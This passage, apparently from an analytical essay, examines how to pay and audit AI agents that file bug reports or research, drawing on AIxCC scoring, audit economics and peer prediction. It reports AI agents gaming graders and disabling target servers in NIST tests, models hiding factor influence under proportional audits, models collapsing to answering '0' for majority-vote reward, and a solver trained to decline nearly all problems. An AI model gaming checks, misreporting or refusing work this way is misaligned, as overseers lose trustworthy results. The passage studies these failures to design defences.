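The paper offers a more practical test. A new rule has certainly helped if it saved more on reviews and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid reports of severe flaws. Suppose a rule saves $200,000 a year and the company receives two fewer such reports. If a breach costs $80,000, the missing reports could have cost the company at most $160,000, so the rule was worthwhile. If a breach costs $500,000, the possible loss is $1 million, and the test is inconclusive because attackers might never find either flaw.

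A payer should track the number of valid severe reports as well as the confirmed rate. In the model, each remaining researcher succeeds more often as others leave, so a platform's figures for individual researchers can improve while the software becomes less safe.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge penalised bad submissions

A payer can also make earnings depend on how often a filer is right. DARPA (2025) announced an $8.5 million final for seven teams, and its organisers had to ensure that no team could win by flooding the checker with guesses.

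An input that triggered a flaw was worth up to two points and a patch up to six. Entrants could earn up to one more point for judging whether a supplied flaw report was true, and up to seven for correctly linking related findings. A wrong link cost points. Late submissions received as little as half the normal value. For each piece of software, or challenge, the organisers then multiplied the total by an accuracy term:

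AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the entrant's counted submissions that were accurate. Under the guide, an input that fails to trigger a crash is inaccurate, as is a patch that fixes none of the known flaws. A working input that repeats an earlier one doesn't affect r. Neither does a patch that builds but fails the tests of the program's normal functions, because real developers also revise patches after a failed test.

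Suppose two entrants each find the same five flaws in one challenge and submit a working input and a correct patch for each flaw. Ignoring lateness and links, each entrant earns 40 points for these ten accurate submissions. The careful entrant also submits one bad patch, while the careless entrant submits 40 bad patches.

| | Careful entrant | Careless entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate submissions | 10 | 10 |
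| Inaccurate submissions | 1 | 40 |
| Accuracy, r | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier, AM | 0.9999 | 0.59 |
| Final score | 40.0 | 23.6 |

The formula penalizes occasional mistakes very lightly. For an entrant with ten accurate submissions and no errors, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average from the chance of success and loses less than 0.003 from the chance of failure. The penalty for another error is greatest when about 40% of submissions are accurate. Even then, a guess of average value raises the expected score if it has more than about an 11% chance of being right. An entrant in that position would score better on average by withholding drafts as inaccurate as curl's reports in 2025, about 5% of which were right, and submitting drafts as accurate as curl's reports in spring 2026.

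The multiplier also can't deter an entrant that has no other points to lose. An entrant that submits 100 drafts, five of them correct and worth four points each, keeps 3.7 of its 20 points, which is still more than it would get by submitting nothing. In a bounty, someone could file guesses from a new account and keep good reports on another, though a deposit would at least cost the new account some money.

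The penalty decided second place in the final. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team called Theori would have scored 227.0 without it and Trail of Bits 220.0. The penalty reduced Theori's score to 210.7 and Trail of Bits' to 219.4, so Theori finished third. Second place was worth $3 million and third place $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025), so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million.

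Theori lost just 7% of its points even though only 32% of its patches were accurate, because the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges and the multiplier applied to each challenge separately. Zhang and colleagues think the bursts probably came from details of how the system worked, such as generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates. If so, a large prize did not prevent an engineering mistake, even though it gave every team a good reason to look for such mistakes.

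Unlike a bounty programme, the organisers had planted most of the flaws themselves and could test submissions automatically. Without a way to identify false reports, a programme can't calculate r.

### When the checker becomes the target

When a program decides who gets paid, an agent can profit by passing its checks without doing the work. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes two ways this happened in tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score for work that doesn't fulfill the task's intent.

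They searched old test records for both. On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating they list produced successful solutions in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. On an internal security benchmark the figure was 4.8%, because agents disabled the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases.

A bounty programme can have both problems. *From Reviewers' Lens* includes a HackerOne report that reviewers closed as spam because it reused a demonstration someone had already published. The demonstration might have run perfectly, so only a check for novelty would expose the copying. In grader gaming, the demonstration would make the checking program record a success although no attack took place.

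NIST's *Background* defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the agent understood or meant. The same rule is sensible for payment, because it lets a payer reject a demonstration that proves nothing, without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

The checker should run on a machine that the filer's code can't alter. The payer can place a fresh secret value where only a successful attack could read it, then require the demonstration to return it. The payer can also keep some tests private. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch had to stop every known input that triggered the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers, so an entrant couldn't pass with a patch that blocked only its own input.

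Automatic checks still pass many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents inputs that triggered the competition's flaws and asked for patches. Of the fixes that passed every automatic check, manual reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. The patches cost about $340 in model fees, while checking them by hand took two person-weeks. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so current error rates may well be lower, but checking patches by hand is likely to remain more expensive than generating them.

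Rerunning the analysis in a research report can show that the agent did the work it describes, but not that the results support its claim. For example, an agent might correctly calculate a figure for all firms from a survey, then report it as the figure for small firms. Rerunning the calculation would confirm the number and miss the error, so someone also has to compare the claim with what the survey measured.

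A rerun can also reproduce a fluke. Suppose a method has no effect, but each experiment has a 5% chance of appearing to show one. An agent that runs 50 experiments has a 92% chance of at least one false success, and it can report that one and omit the rest. If the payer repeats the experiment with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), it will get the same false success. A new seed would usually expose it. The payer should also ask how many experiments the agent ran.

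*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. It found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small and covers mainly computing research. A payer can fix this problem fairly easily by asking for those records before the work starts, since an agent can save them automatically.

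### Letting an AI do the triage

If people can't review every report, a payer might ask a model to reject the bad ones. *From Reviewers' Lens* tested this on public HackerOne reports. GPT-5 classified 82% of the test reports correctly. Accepting every report would have been more accurate, because 86% of them were valid.

GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports and only 27.5% of the invalid ones. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task recognised 96% and 42.5% respectively. Many errors involved plausible reports outside the programme's scope, or reports whose evidence was mostly in screenshots. Giving a model a list of common reasons for rejection improved its detection of invalid reports, though the researchers tried this on only one type of vulnerability.

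In a queue like curl's in 2025, five of every 100 reports might be valid. If GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, filtering with it would leave reviewers with 73 of those 100 reports and raise the valid share from 5% to about 6%. It would also discard about one valid report in eleven. The specially trained model would leave 59 reports, 8% of them valid. Either model would save reviewers time, but their job would be much the same because most of the reports would still be invalid.

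The test used 2025 models that saw only a report's text. A newer agent that can read the product's source code and run the demonstration might do far better. There is a little evidence on this from the AI Cyber Challenge, whose organisers sent out 13 flaw reports without proof, eight true and five false. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement classified ten and nine of them correctly, compared with the eight that would have been correct if every report had been called true.

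Other entrants confirmed a report only when they had an input that triggered the flaw. One confirmed seven reports and another confirmed one, all correctly, but a third matched its inputs to two false reports. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods, and some systems had crashed before the end. Still, the results show the same trade-off as GitGuardian's complaint, since the entrant that confirmed only one report left seven true ones unconfirmed.

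Using AI to choose which reports people read first is safer than using it to reject reports outright. The AI can also fill in missing details or attempt a demonstration, and the payer can check the demonstration's result.

Human triage is also biased. *From Reviewers' Lens* compared very similar reports that had received different verdicts and found that filers with higher reputations tended to do better. A model trained on those verdicts could learn the same preference if it saw the filer's reputation. Hiding the filer's name and record during the technical check would prevent this, though the payer could still use reputation to decide which reports to read first.

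### Getting filers to check first

All of this would matter less if operators checked their agents' drafts. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled when a worker who delegates a task to AI will bother to check the answer. The value of checking with effort s is

(1 − a) × [(b + l)w − k] × φ(s) − C(s).

The AI is right with probability a. The worker gains b from a correct result and loses l from a wrong one. If the worker catches an error, redoing the task costs k and succeeds with probability w. φ(s) is the share of errors the worker catches with effort s, and C(s) is the cost of that effort.

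The paper's standard values are a = 0.65, w = 0.75, b = 8 and l = 6, and this example sets k to 2.5. Each error the worker catches is then worth 8, and since the AI errs in 35% of tasks, catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task before the cost of checking. A worker who isn't very good at spotting errors would put in about half the maximum effort and catch 23% of them. If wrong answers carried no loss, catching every error would be worth only 1.2 per task, and the same worker wouldn't check at all.

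A more accurate AI can have the same effect. If a rises to 0.9 and the loss stays at 6, this worker again stops checking. The results are better overall, but nobody catches the remaining errors.

An operator with a false vulnerability report has even less incentive to check it. In the model, the worker can redo the task correctly, but nobody can make a non-existent flaw real. The operator can only discard the draft, so checking saves at most the filing cost and any penalty for being wrong.

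Even if a programme requires a demonstration, an operator can send untested scripts and use the payer's machine to find the ones that work, as long as there is no penalty for failed submissions. The AI Cyber Challenge discouraged this by counting an input that failed to trigger a crash as inaccurate. A bounty programme could do the same, and publish its test environment so that filers can run their scripts before submitting them. Publishing the environment would also save honest researchers the work of building it themselves.

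However, a dishonest operator could use the published environment to practise fooling the checker, so the payer should keep some tests private and have a person audit a random sample of the demonstrations that pass.

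## Setting audit rates, penalties and the auditor's own pay

Audits are expensive, so a payer wants to carry out only as many as it takes to keep filers honest. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a decision in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his idea to AI agents in training, whereas in a bounty the operator makes this decision.

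### How often to audit

Suppose an unsupported report has got through triage, and the payer will pay for it unless an audit exposes it. The operator gains G if nobody audits the report and loses F if an audit catches it. At an audit rate of a, filing the report earns (1 − a)G − aF on average, so it stops being profitable once

a ≥ G/(G + F).

If the auditor catches only a share s of the false reports it examines, the audit rate has to be higher:

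a ≥ G/(s(G + F)).

The table shows the rates needed when G is $500.

| Loss when caught, F | Auditor catches every false report | Auditor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | Not possible |
| $500 | 50% | 100% |
| $4,500 | 10% | 20% |
| $49,500 | 1% | 2% |

In the first row, the payer withholds the bounty for a bad report but imposes no further penalty. The operator has nothing to lose by submitting bad reports, so it will stop only if the payer audits every report and catches every bad one.

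The required audit rates are lower if the operator could earn the same $500 honestly, because faking then gains only the work it saves. Suppose that work is worth $200, and an operator caught faking loses the $500 payment and pays a $500 fine. Accurate audits of 20% of reports are then enough, since a 20% chance of being $1,000 worse off cancels the $200 saving. Wrongly rejecting true reports weakens the deterrent, because honest operators then risk the fine too. If audits reject 80% of fakes and 30% of true reports, faking raises an audited report's chance of rejection by only 50 percentage points, so the required audit rate doubles to 40%.

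Large penalties work only if the payer can collect them. A stranger who files from a new account can avoid any fine by abandoning the account. If replacing it costs $5, the penalty F is effectively $5, however large the official fine, and the payer has to audit 99% of reports that could each gain $500. If the payer can withhold $2,000 in bounties that an operator has earned but not yet received, the required audit rate falls to 20%. A deposit has a similar effect, because the payer already holds the money.

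A penalty that the payer can collect only once also deters less as the number of false reports grows. The operator with $2,000 at stake could file 100 false reports at once. At a 20% audit rate, about 80 would go unaudited and earn $40,000 in total, and the operator would lose a total of $2,000 for the rest.

The payer could instead delay payment and cancel the whole batch if an audit catches one false report. Even at a 5% audit rate, 100 false reports would have only a 0.6% chance of all escaping detection. But an honest operator whose batch of 100 contained five mistakes would have a 23% chance of losing payment for the whole batch. A fairer rule would cancel a batch only when audits find a far higher share of false reports than careful operators usually submit.

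A developer scoring a model in training can always collect penalties, since the model can't leave and the developer can deduct as many points as it likes. But the model may learn to avoid answering.

### When the auditor responds to incentives too

These calculations assume that audits happen at the rate the payer sets. Often, though, a reviewer, a contractor or another model decides which reports to check, and that auditor may stop checking if it seldom finds anything. Economists call this an inspection game.

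In the simplest version that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the filer saves W by faking and ends up D worse off if an audit catches the fake. The auditor receives R for catching a false report, loses L for auditing a true one, and spends k on every audit. If neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, then

- audit rate = W/D
- share of honest reports = (R − k)/(R + L)

The first formula comes from the filer's choice. If auditors checked more often than W/D, nobody would fake, and if they checked less often, everybody would. The second likewise comes from the auditor's choice, and it is the level of honesty at which an audit earns exactly what it costs. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium because both sides vary what they do.

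Suppose a filer can save $200 by faking a $500 report, and an audit costs the auditor $20 of time, plus another $20 if the filer is honest.

| Fine | Auditor's reward per catch | Audit rate | Honest reports | False reports nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | 25% | 80% | 15% of all reports |
| $1,500 | $180 | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| $300 | $380 | 25% | 90% | 7.5% |

When the payer raises the fine from $300 to $1,500, filers at first become honest, because at a 25% audit rate faking now costs them $500 on average and saves only $200. Auditors then find so few false reports that they lose money on auditing, so they audit less. Once the audit rate drops below 10%, faking pays again. Filers return to being honest 80% of the time, because that level depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. The payer funds fewer audits, but more false reports go undetected.

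Raising the auditor's reward makes filers more honest. Auditors become willing to search even when only one report in ten is false, and the threat of a search deters filers from lying.

Political scientists have called this effect the paradox of penalties since around 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to have discovered it. They cite laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did reduce inspection but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. A heavier fine may therefore improve honesty somewhat in practice.

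Real filers and auditors may not settle at the equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues note that learning agents can circle around it. When filers behave well, auditors check less, so filers start cheating and auditors check more again. A payer who looked at the figures while cheating was low might conclude that the audits were a waste of money and cancel them.

The paradox disappears if the auditor can't cut back on audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a payer who commits to audit rates in advance, and proves that a heavier penalty never makes such a payer worse off. The payer can lower the audit rate in proportion to the increase in the penalty, which preserves the deterrent and saves money. A payer who wants fines to work should therefore set the audit rate by a fixed rule and choose at random which reports to audit.

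### Training an auditor alongside the agent

Agarwal and colleagues tried to keep the auditor from reducing its effort by changing the rewards during training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver read a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. Standard tests established whether the program was correct.

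The researchers assigned a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that it caught, 0.1 for declining to write one, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for a wrong program that it missed. The two models trained on separate rewards. Over 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight sets of these rewards, favouring sets that had recently produced valuable outcomes.

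At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses to unfamiliar problems were wrong programs. The table shows that share after training.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The model trained on changing rewards produced 52% fewer wrong programs than the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, 56.75% of its programs were wrong, compared with 84% for the model trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%.

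Most of this improvement came from declining more often, not from better programming. When the trained solver had to answer every problem, it failed on 58% of the first set and 85% of the LiveCodeBench set, about as often as the original model. But the problems it had chosen to decline were mostly ones it couldn't solve. When it had to answer those, it failed on 86% of them in the first set and 99% in LiveCodeBench.

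A payer with overworked reviewers might welcome an agent like this, since false reports it doesn't file need no review. By the researchers' scoring, however, the model did worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model, partly because they valued a caught error at 0.5 and declining at only 0.1. A payer might well reverse those values. But the model also solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the one trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, which would matter to a payer who needs every real flaw found.

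Rewarding an agent for declining can easily make it decline too often. In one experiment, a solver trained alone and given 0.1 points for declining did so 97.5% of the time.

In the run with default rewards, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because correct programs had become so common that auditing was unrewarding. The inspection game predicts this, but about 60% of the solver's responses to unfamiliar problems were still wrong at the end of training, so there should have been plenty to catch. The auditor's other rewards may explain more, because it lost nothing by declining to test a wrong program but lost two points for a malformed test.

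The experiment is weak evidence that choosing rewards by their results is worthwhile. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The controller used each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their values were almost identical. None of the main comparisons tested switching sets at random, which might have worked just as well. The model is small and old by 2026 standards, and programs are unusually easy to test.

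### Choosing which reports to audit

Auditing the boldest claims most often can encourage filers to say less than they know, even though it seems a sensible way to spend a limited budget. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen.

Language models rated, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in a question, such as a paragraph of background or a number in a maths problem, affected the answer. To check a rating, an auditor changed that factor three times and measured the fraction of changes that altered the model's answer. The model lost points equal to the square of the difference between its rating and that fraction.

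Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. Three trials can't produce exactly one half, so even a truthful rating of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points per audit. If the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, a factor rated 0 is never audited and loses nothing, so an agent scores better by hiding the factor's influence than by reporting it. If the auditor instead picks factors at random, regardless of their ratings, a rating of 0 loses an average of 0.333 points per audit, four times as much as the truthful rating.

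Zhang and colleagues calculated how a perfectly calculating agent would respond to each rule, using 4,000 sets of real measurements.

| Audit rule | What the simulated agent did |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the rating | Suppressed 36.9% of factors to zero |
| In proportion, plus a bonus for each factor reported | Inflated 63.1% of factors |
| Independent of the rating | Rated every factor truthfully |
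| 10% of the budget independent, the rest in proportion | Rated about 98% truthfully |

In the first result, proportional auditing seems to have led the agent to conceal every factor that mattered. The agent counted as truthful on the other 63.1% of factors, but these seem to be the ones with no effect, for which zero was the correct rating. When Zhang and colleagues added the bonus, the agent inflated exactly the same share of factors, which they describe as having no effect.

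The 10% figure isn't universal either. Zhang and colleagues derive the minimum share of the budget that must be independent of the ratings for telling the truth to beat reporting all zeros, and it depends on how noisy the audits are. If a question has five factors, two of which change the answer half the time and three of which never do, the minimum is 45% with three trials per audit and about 8% with thirty. Ten per cent probably sufficed in the simulation because many factors changed the answer either every time or never, which left little noise.

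In tests, five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families chose from a menu of possible ratings. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose to suppress under proportional auditing and to tell the truth under independent auditing. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, more clearly in the two strongest models. An operator can work out the best option and put it in the agent's instructions, so a payer shouldn't rely on the model failing to find it.

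A bounty that pays more for severe flaws rewards exaggeration, as the version with the bonus does, so it is reasonable to audit severe claims more often. But the payer should also audit some claims that attract little attention, such as a security firm's statement that it examined a component and found nothing. If nobody ever checks such statements, the firm can save money by skipping the examination.

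Random audits also let a payer measure how many false reports it receives. For this purpose, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing more where the result is harder to predict, while keeping a minimum rate everywhere. If 50% of reports are false in one group and 5% in another, the paper's formula gives the first group about 2.3 times the audit rate of the second. The payer should group reports by something filers can't easily change, or filers will move to the group with fewer audits.

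It also warns against checking the results continually and acting as soon as they look decisive. In 200 simulated sequences of up to 3,000 cases, checked after every case, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of sequences. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of sequences, but were wider. A payer who watches a daily chart of false reports should either use intervals of this kind or decide in advance when to look.

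### Auditing many filers at once

When many people file, the payer also has to choose an audit rate for each kind of claim. Das and colleagues analyse filers who may claim a more lucrative type than their true one. In a bug bounty, the types could be severity levels. Suppose the payer gives $50 of merchandise for an ordinary bug, $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one and $10,000 for a critical one. Anyone caught exaggerating must return the payment and pay a $2,000 fine.

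To keep the most that a liar can expect down to u, the payer needs an audit rate for each claim of

(payment − u)/(payment + fine).

Setting u at $50 removes the temptation even for someone with an ordinary bug. This requires auditing just over 18% of low claims, 49% of medium claims and 83% of critical claims. The next table shows what happens if the payer audits critical claims less often but keeps the other rates the same.

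| Audit rate for critical claims | Average earnings from falsely claiming critical | Who lies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2,800 | Everyone without a critical flaw |
| 70% | $1,600 | Filers with bugs or low flaws |
| 80% | $400 | Filers with ordinary bugs |
| 84% | −$80 | Nobody |

Filers with the least to report are the first to lie, because they earn the least by telling the truth. Behavior changes abruptly at each threshold audit rate. In one example from the paper, with only two types of filer, everyone lies if the payer audits slightly under a quarter of high claims, and everyone tells the truth if it audits slightly more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, the payer's result could be as low as 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 just above it. A payer unsure of the threshold should therefore round its estimate up.

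High audit rates needn't be expensive as long as filers are honest. Suppose 300 people file reports, of whom 150 have found ordinary bugs, 100 low-severity flaws, 45 medium-severity flaws and 5 critical ones. If they all tell the truth, the payer needs only about 45 audits.

But the same 45 audits won't deter lying if everyone claims a critical flaw at once. Each claim would then have a 15% chance of an audit, and lying would earn $8,200 on average. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain audit budget, here 200 audits, everyone claiming the top type can sustain itself, because each false claim makes the others less likely to be audited. With 45 audits, the payer may receive honest reports for months, then lose control when enough people start exaggerating at the same time.

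Narrowing the gap between the top two payments reduces this risk. If a report of a critical flaw paid $4,000 instead of $10,000, the budget needed to stop widespread lying would fall from 200 audits to 100.

Das and colleagues prove that adjusting audit rates after seeing each week's claims gives no advantage over well-chosen fixed rates if the payer can buy as many audits as it wants and penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments. A payer in that position can publish its rates and keep them fixed.

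These are mathematical results, and nobody has tested them on a bounty. The model assumes that audits always expose a lie, that the payer can collect the penalties, and that no single filer is large enough to affect the overall mix of claims. An operator running hundreds of agents under different names could violate the last assumption by filing enough claims to shift that mix.

### What to pay the auditor

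An auditor's finding that a report is false is also a report, so a bonus for each such finding is a proxy reward that the auditor can game. An auditor that judges its own accusations could earn the bonus by rejecting every report. Agarwal and colleagues therefore have a separate judge, such as a person, decide the cases that the auditor raises.

Even with a separate judge, an auditor can profit from challenging every report if the judge sometimes errs and the bonus for each condemned report is large. Suppose every filer tries to be honest but 5% of reports are wrong by mistake. The judge condemns 90% of false reports and 5% of true ones, so it would condemn 9.25% of all reports. If an audit costs the auditor $20, and the auditor loses another $20 when the judge clears the report, any bonus above about $412 makes it profitable to send every report to the judge. About half of the condemned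 reports would be true. Agarwal and colleagues show that both sides can get stuck here, with filers staying honest and the auditor challenging everyone.

A flat fee per audit removes the reward for accusations, but it also lets the auditor skim each report and approve it. To expose this, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every report the auditor flags and a random sample of those it passes. Neither the filer nor the auditor knows which reports are in the sample. The payer can then penalise the auditor for missing a false report.

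The sample also lets the payer estimate how many false reports it receives, if it weights the results correctly. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 reports, and the judge finds 60 of them false. The judge also reads 45 of the 900 unflagged reports and finds three false. Since the judge read one in 20 of the unflagged reports, the best estimate is that 60 of them are false, for a total of 120 false reports, or 12%. Dividing the 63 known false reports by the 145 that the judge read would give 43%. The 12% estimate is rough because the judge found only three false reports in the sample, so the true number among the 900 could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 150.

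Another way to test the auditor is to plant reports that the payer already knows to be true or false. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman showing that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest. The payer should plant true reports as well as false ones. If it plants ten of each, adds $50 to the auditor's fee for every correct verdict and deducts $50 for every wrong one, an auditor that rejects everything or approves everything gains nothing. The planted reports have to look like ordinary submissions, or the auditor will learn to recognise them and check only those carefully.

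A dishonest filer may also try to bribe the auditor to stay silent. If getting caught would cost the filer $5,000, it could profitably offer the auditor almost that much, so a heavier fine makes a larger bribe worthwhile. Becker and fellow economist George Stigler argued in 1974 for paying enforcers enough to make bribes unattractive.

An AI auditor can pass false claims even without a deal with the filer. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so an auditor built on the same model as the filer's agent may accept a false claim because it would have made that claim itself. The payer can reduce this risk by auditing with a different model and having people judge the random sample.

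## Paying for reports whose truth nobody can check

Audits deter false reports only if the auditor can tell which reports are false before the payment is due. Suppose a firm pays agents to judge whether its suppliers are at risk of failing within two years. An auditor can confirm that an agent read the accounts and copied the figures correctly. But nobody will know for two years whether the judgement was right, and paying agents according to the auditor's opinion of their reports would again reward polish.

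Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give four reasons why a payer may have nothing to check a report against:

- The question has no objective answer, as with the quality of a product.
- The answer exists, but only other people know it, such as how often the product breaks down for its owners.
- The report affects the outcome. A committee member who can veto an applicant will always turn out to have "predicted" the rejection. Likewise, a firm that drops a supplier after a bad assessment may itself cause the supplier to fail.
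- The outcome arrives too late to motivate anyone.

### Paying for a prediction of another report

Miller and colleagues proposed comparing each report with another report on the same subject, a method they called peer prediction. Their worked example is about product ratings, but its probabilities apply equally well to the suppliers.

Suppose half of the suppliers are risky. An agent finds warning signs in 85% of the risky suppliers it examines and 45% of the sound ones. Two agents examine the same supplier separately, and each files either "high risk" or "low risk". If both are honest, each files "high risk" 65% of the time.

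Paying the agents for matching reports would not work. An agent that found no warning signs would still expect a 54% chance that its peer would file "high risk", so it would file "high risk" too.

Under peer prediction, the payer turns each report into a forecast of the peer's report. If an agent files "high risk", the payer calculates a 71% chance that the peer will do the same, and if it files "low risk", a 54% chance. The payer then rewards the agent according to the probability that this forecast gave to what the peer actually filed. With illustrative dollar amounts, the payment could be

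$200 + $100 × ln(probability).

| Agent files | Peer files "high risk" | Peer files "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | $166 | $76 |
| "Low risk" | $138 | $123 |

An agent that found no warning signs now expects $131 from an honest report and $124 from a false one. An agent that found some expects $140 from an honest report and $133 from a false one. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by lying while everyone else is honest. The logarithm produces this result because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probabilities they believe.

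The payer has to know the probabilities, and the agents have to agree with them. An agent's findings must also help predict the report that the payer compares with its own. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI tools for economic theory, describes a machine-generated scheme that didn't meet this last condition. The scheme scored each grader against a statistic constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty.

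Even when all the conditions hold, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both agents file "high risk" without examining anything, each earns $166, compared with an average of $137 for honest work. Neither would gain by switching to "low risk", which would pay $138. Always filing "low risk" is also an equilibrium if both agents do it, though it pays only $123.

Miller and colleagues suggest charging each reporter the amount that some other reporter earns. Total payments are then zero, so the reporters can't earn more as a group by colluding, though colluding still saves them the effort of examining the suppliers. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing each reporter's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert. Random matching makes it harder for strangers to coordinate, but it does little against copies of one model that would give the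 same answer anyway.

Peer prediction also pays little for effort. An agent that always reports "high risk" averages $134 when scored against an honest peer, and examining the supplier would raise that by only about $2.40. That is enough if the examination costs the agent $1, but if it costs $50, the payer has to widen the gap between the best and worst payments to about $1,900.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

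Later mechanisms remove the reward for empty agreement by comparing reports across several tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced one called correlated agreement. For two possible answers, its average score is

(share of agreement on the same supplier) − (share of agreement on different suppliers).

The second term measures how often two agents would agree by chance. With the probabilities above, honest agents agree on the same supplier 62.5% of the time and on different suppliers 54.5% of the time, so they score 0.08. Agents that always file "high risk" always agree in both cases, so they score zero.

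When there are more than two possible answers, the mechanism counts answers x and y as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance, that is, if P(x, y) > P(x)P(y). According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the payer needs to know which pairs meet this condition, but not the exact probabilities. The payer can also use a large number of reports to estimate which pairs meet it.

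The 2016 paper proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that reporting without looking pays strictly less. These results assume that each agent handles several similar, independent tasks. Other strategies can tie with honesty. For example, if every agent swapped the labels "high" and "low", they would all still score 0.08.

A payer with only one question can use the method from Prelec's (2004) *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so a minority opinion can score well.

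### When the reporters are copies of one model

Correlated agreement assumes that agents can agree beyond chance only by examining the supplier, an assumption that copies of one model can easily break. Suppose half of the suppliers have accounts longer than 50 pages, and every copy reports "high risk" for those suppliers and "low risk" for the rest. The copies always agree on the same supplier and agree half the time across different suppliers, so they score 0.5, six times the honest score, even though they have learned nothing about the risk.

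Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

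Rewarding agreement can train a model to give uninformative answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way on science questions learned to answer "0" to every question and earned full reward. In both published examples, the model had worked out the correct answer in its reasoning before writing "0".

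Models trained without correct answers don't always collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports collapse in three models trained on majority votes, but not when the researchers rewarded agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the conditions under which training without correct answers works are unsettled.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version of peer prediction on written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after reading it. The second participant's score is

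log P(peer's answer, given this answer) − log P(peer's answer).

An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict what others wrote. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and the expert was a model about one-sixtieth of their size. The researchers first trained a copy on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, much larger than the expert, worked less well.

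This is encouraging for payers whose reviewers are weaker than the agents they review, but the results varied a lot with the choice of expert. In tests that paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions. With one expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive, though this often did not happen with a smaller expert.

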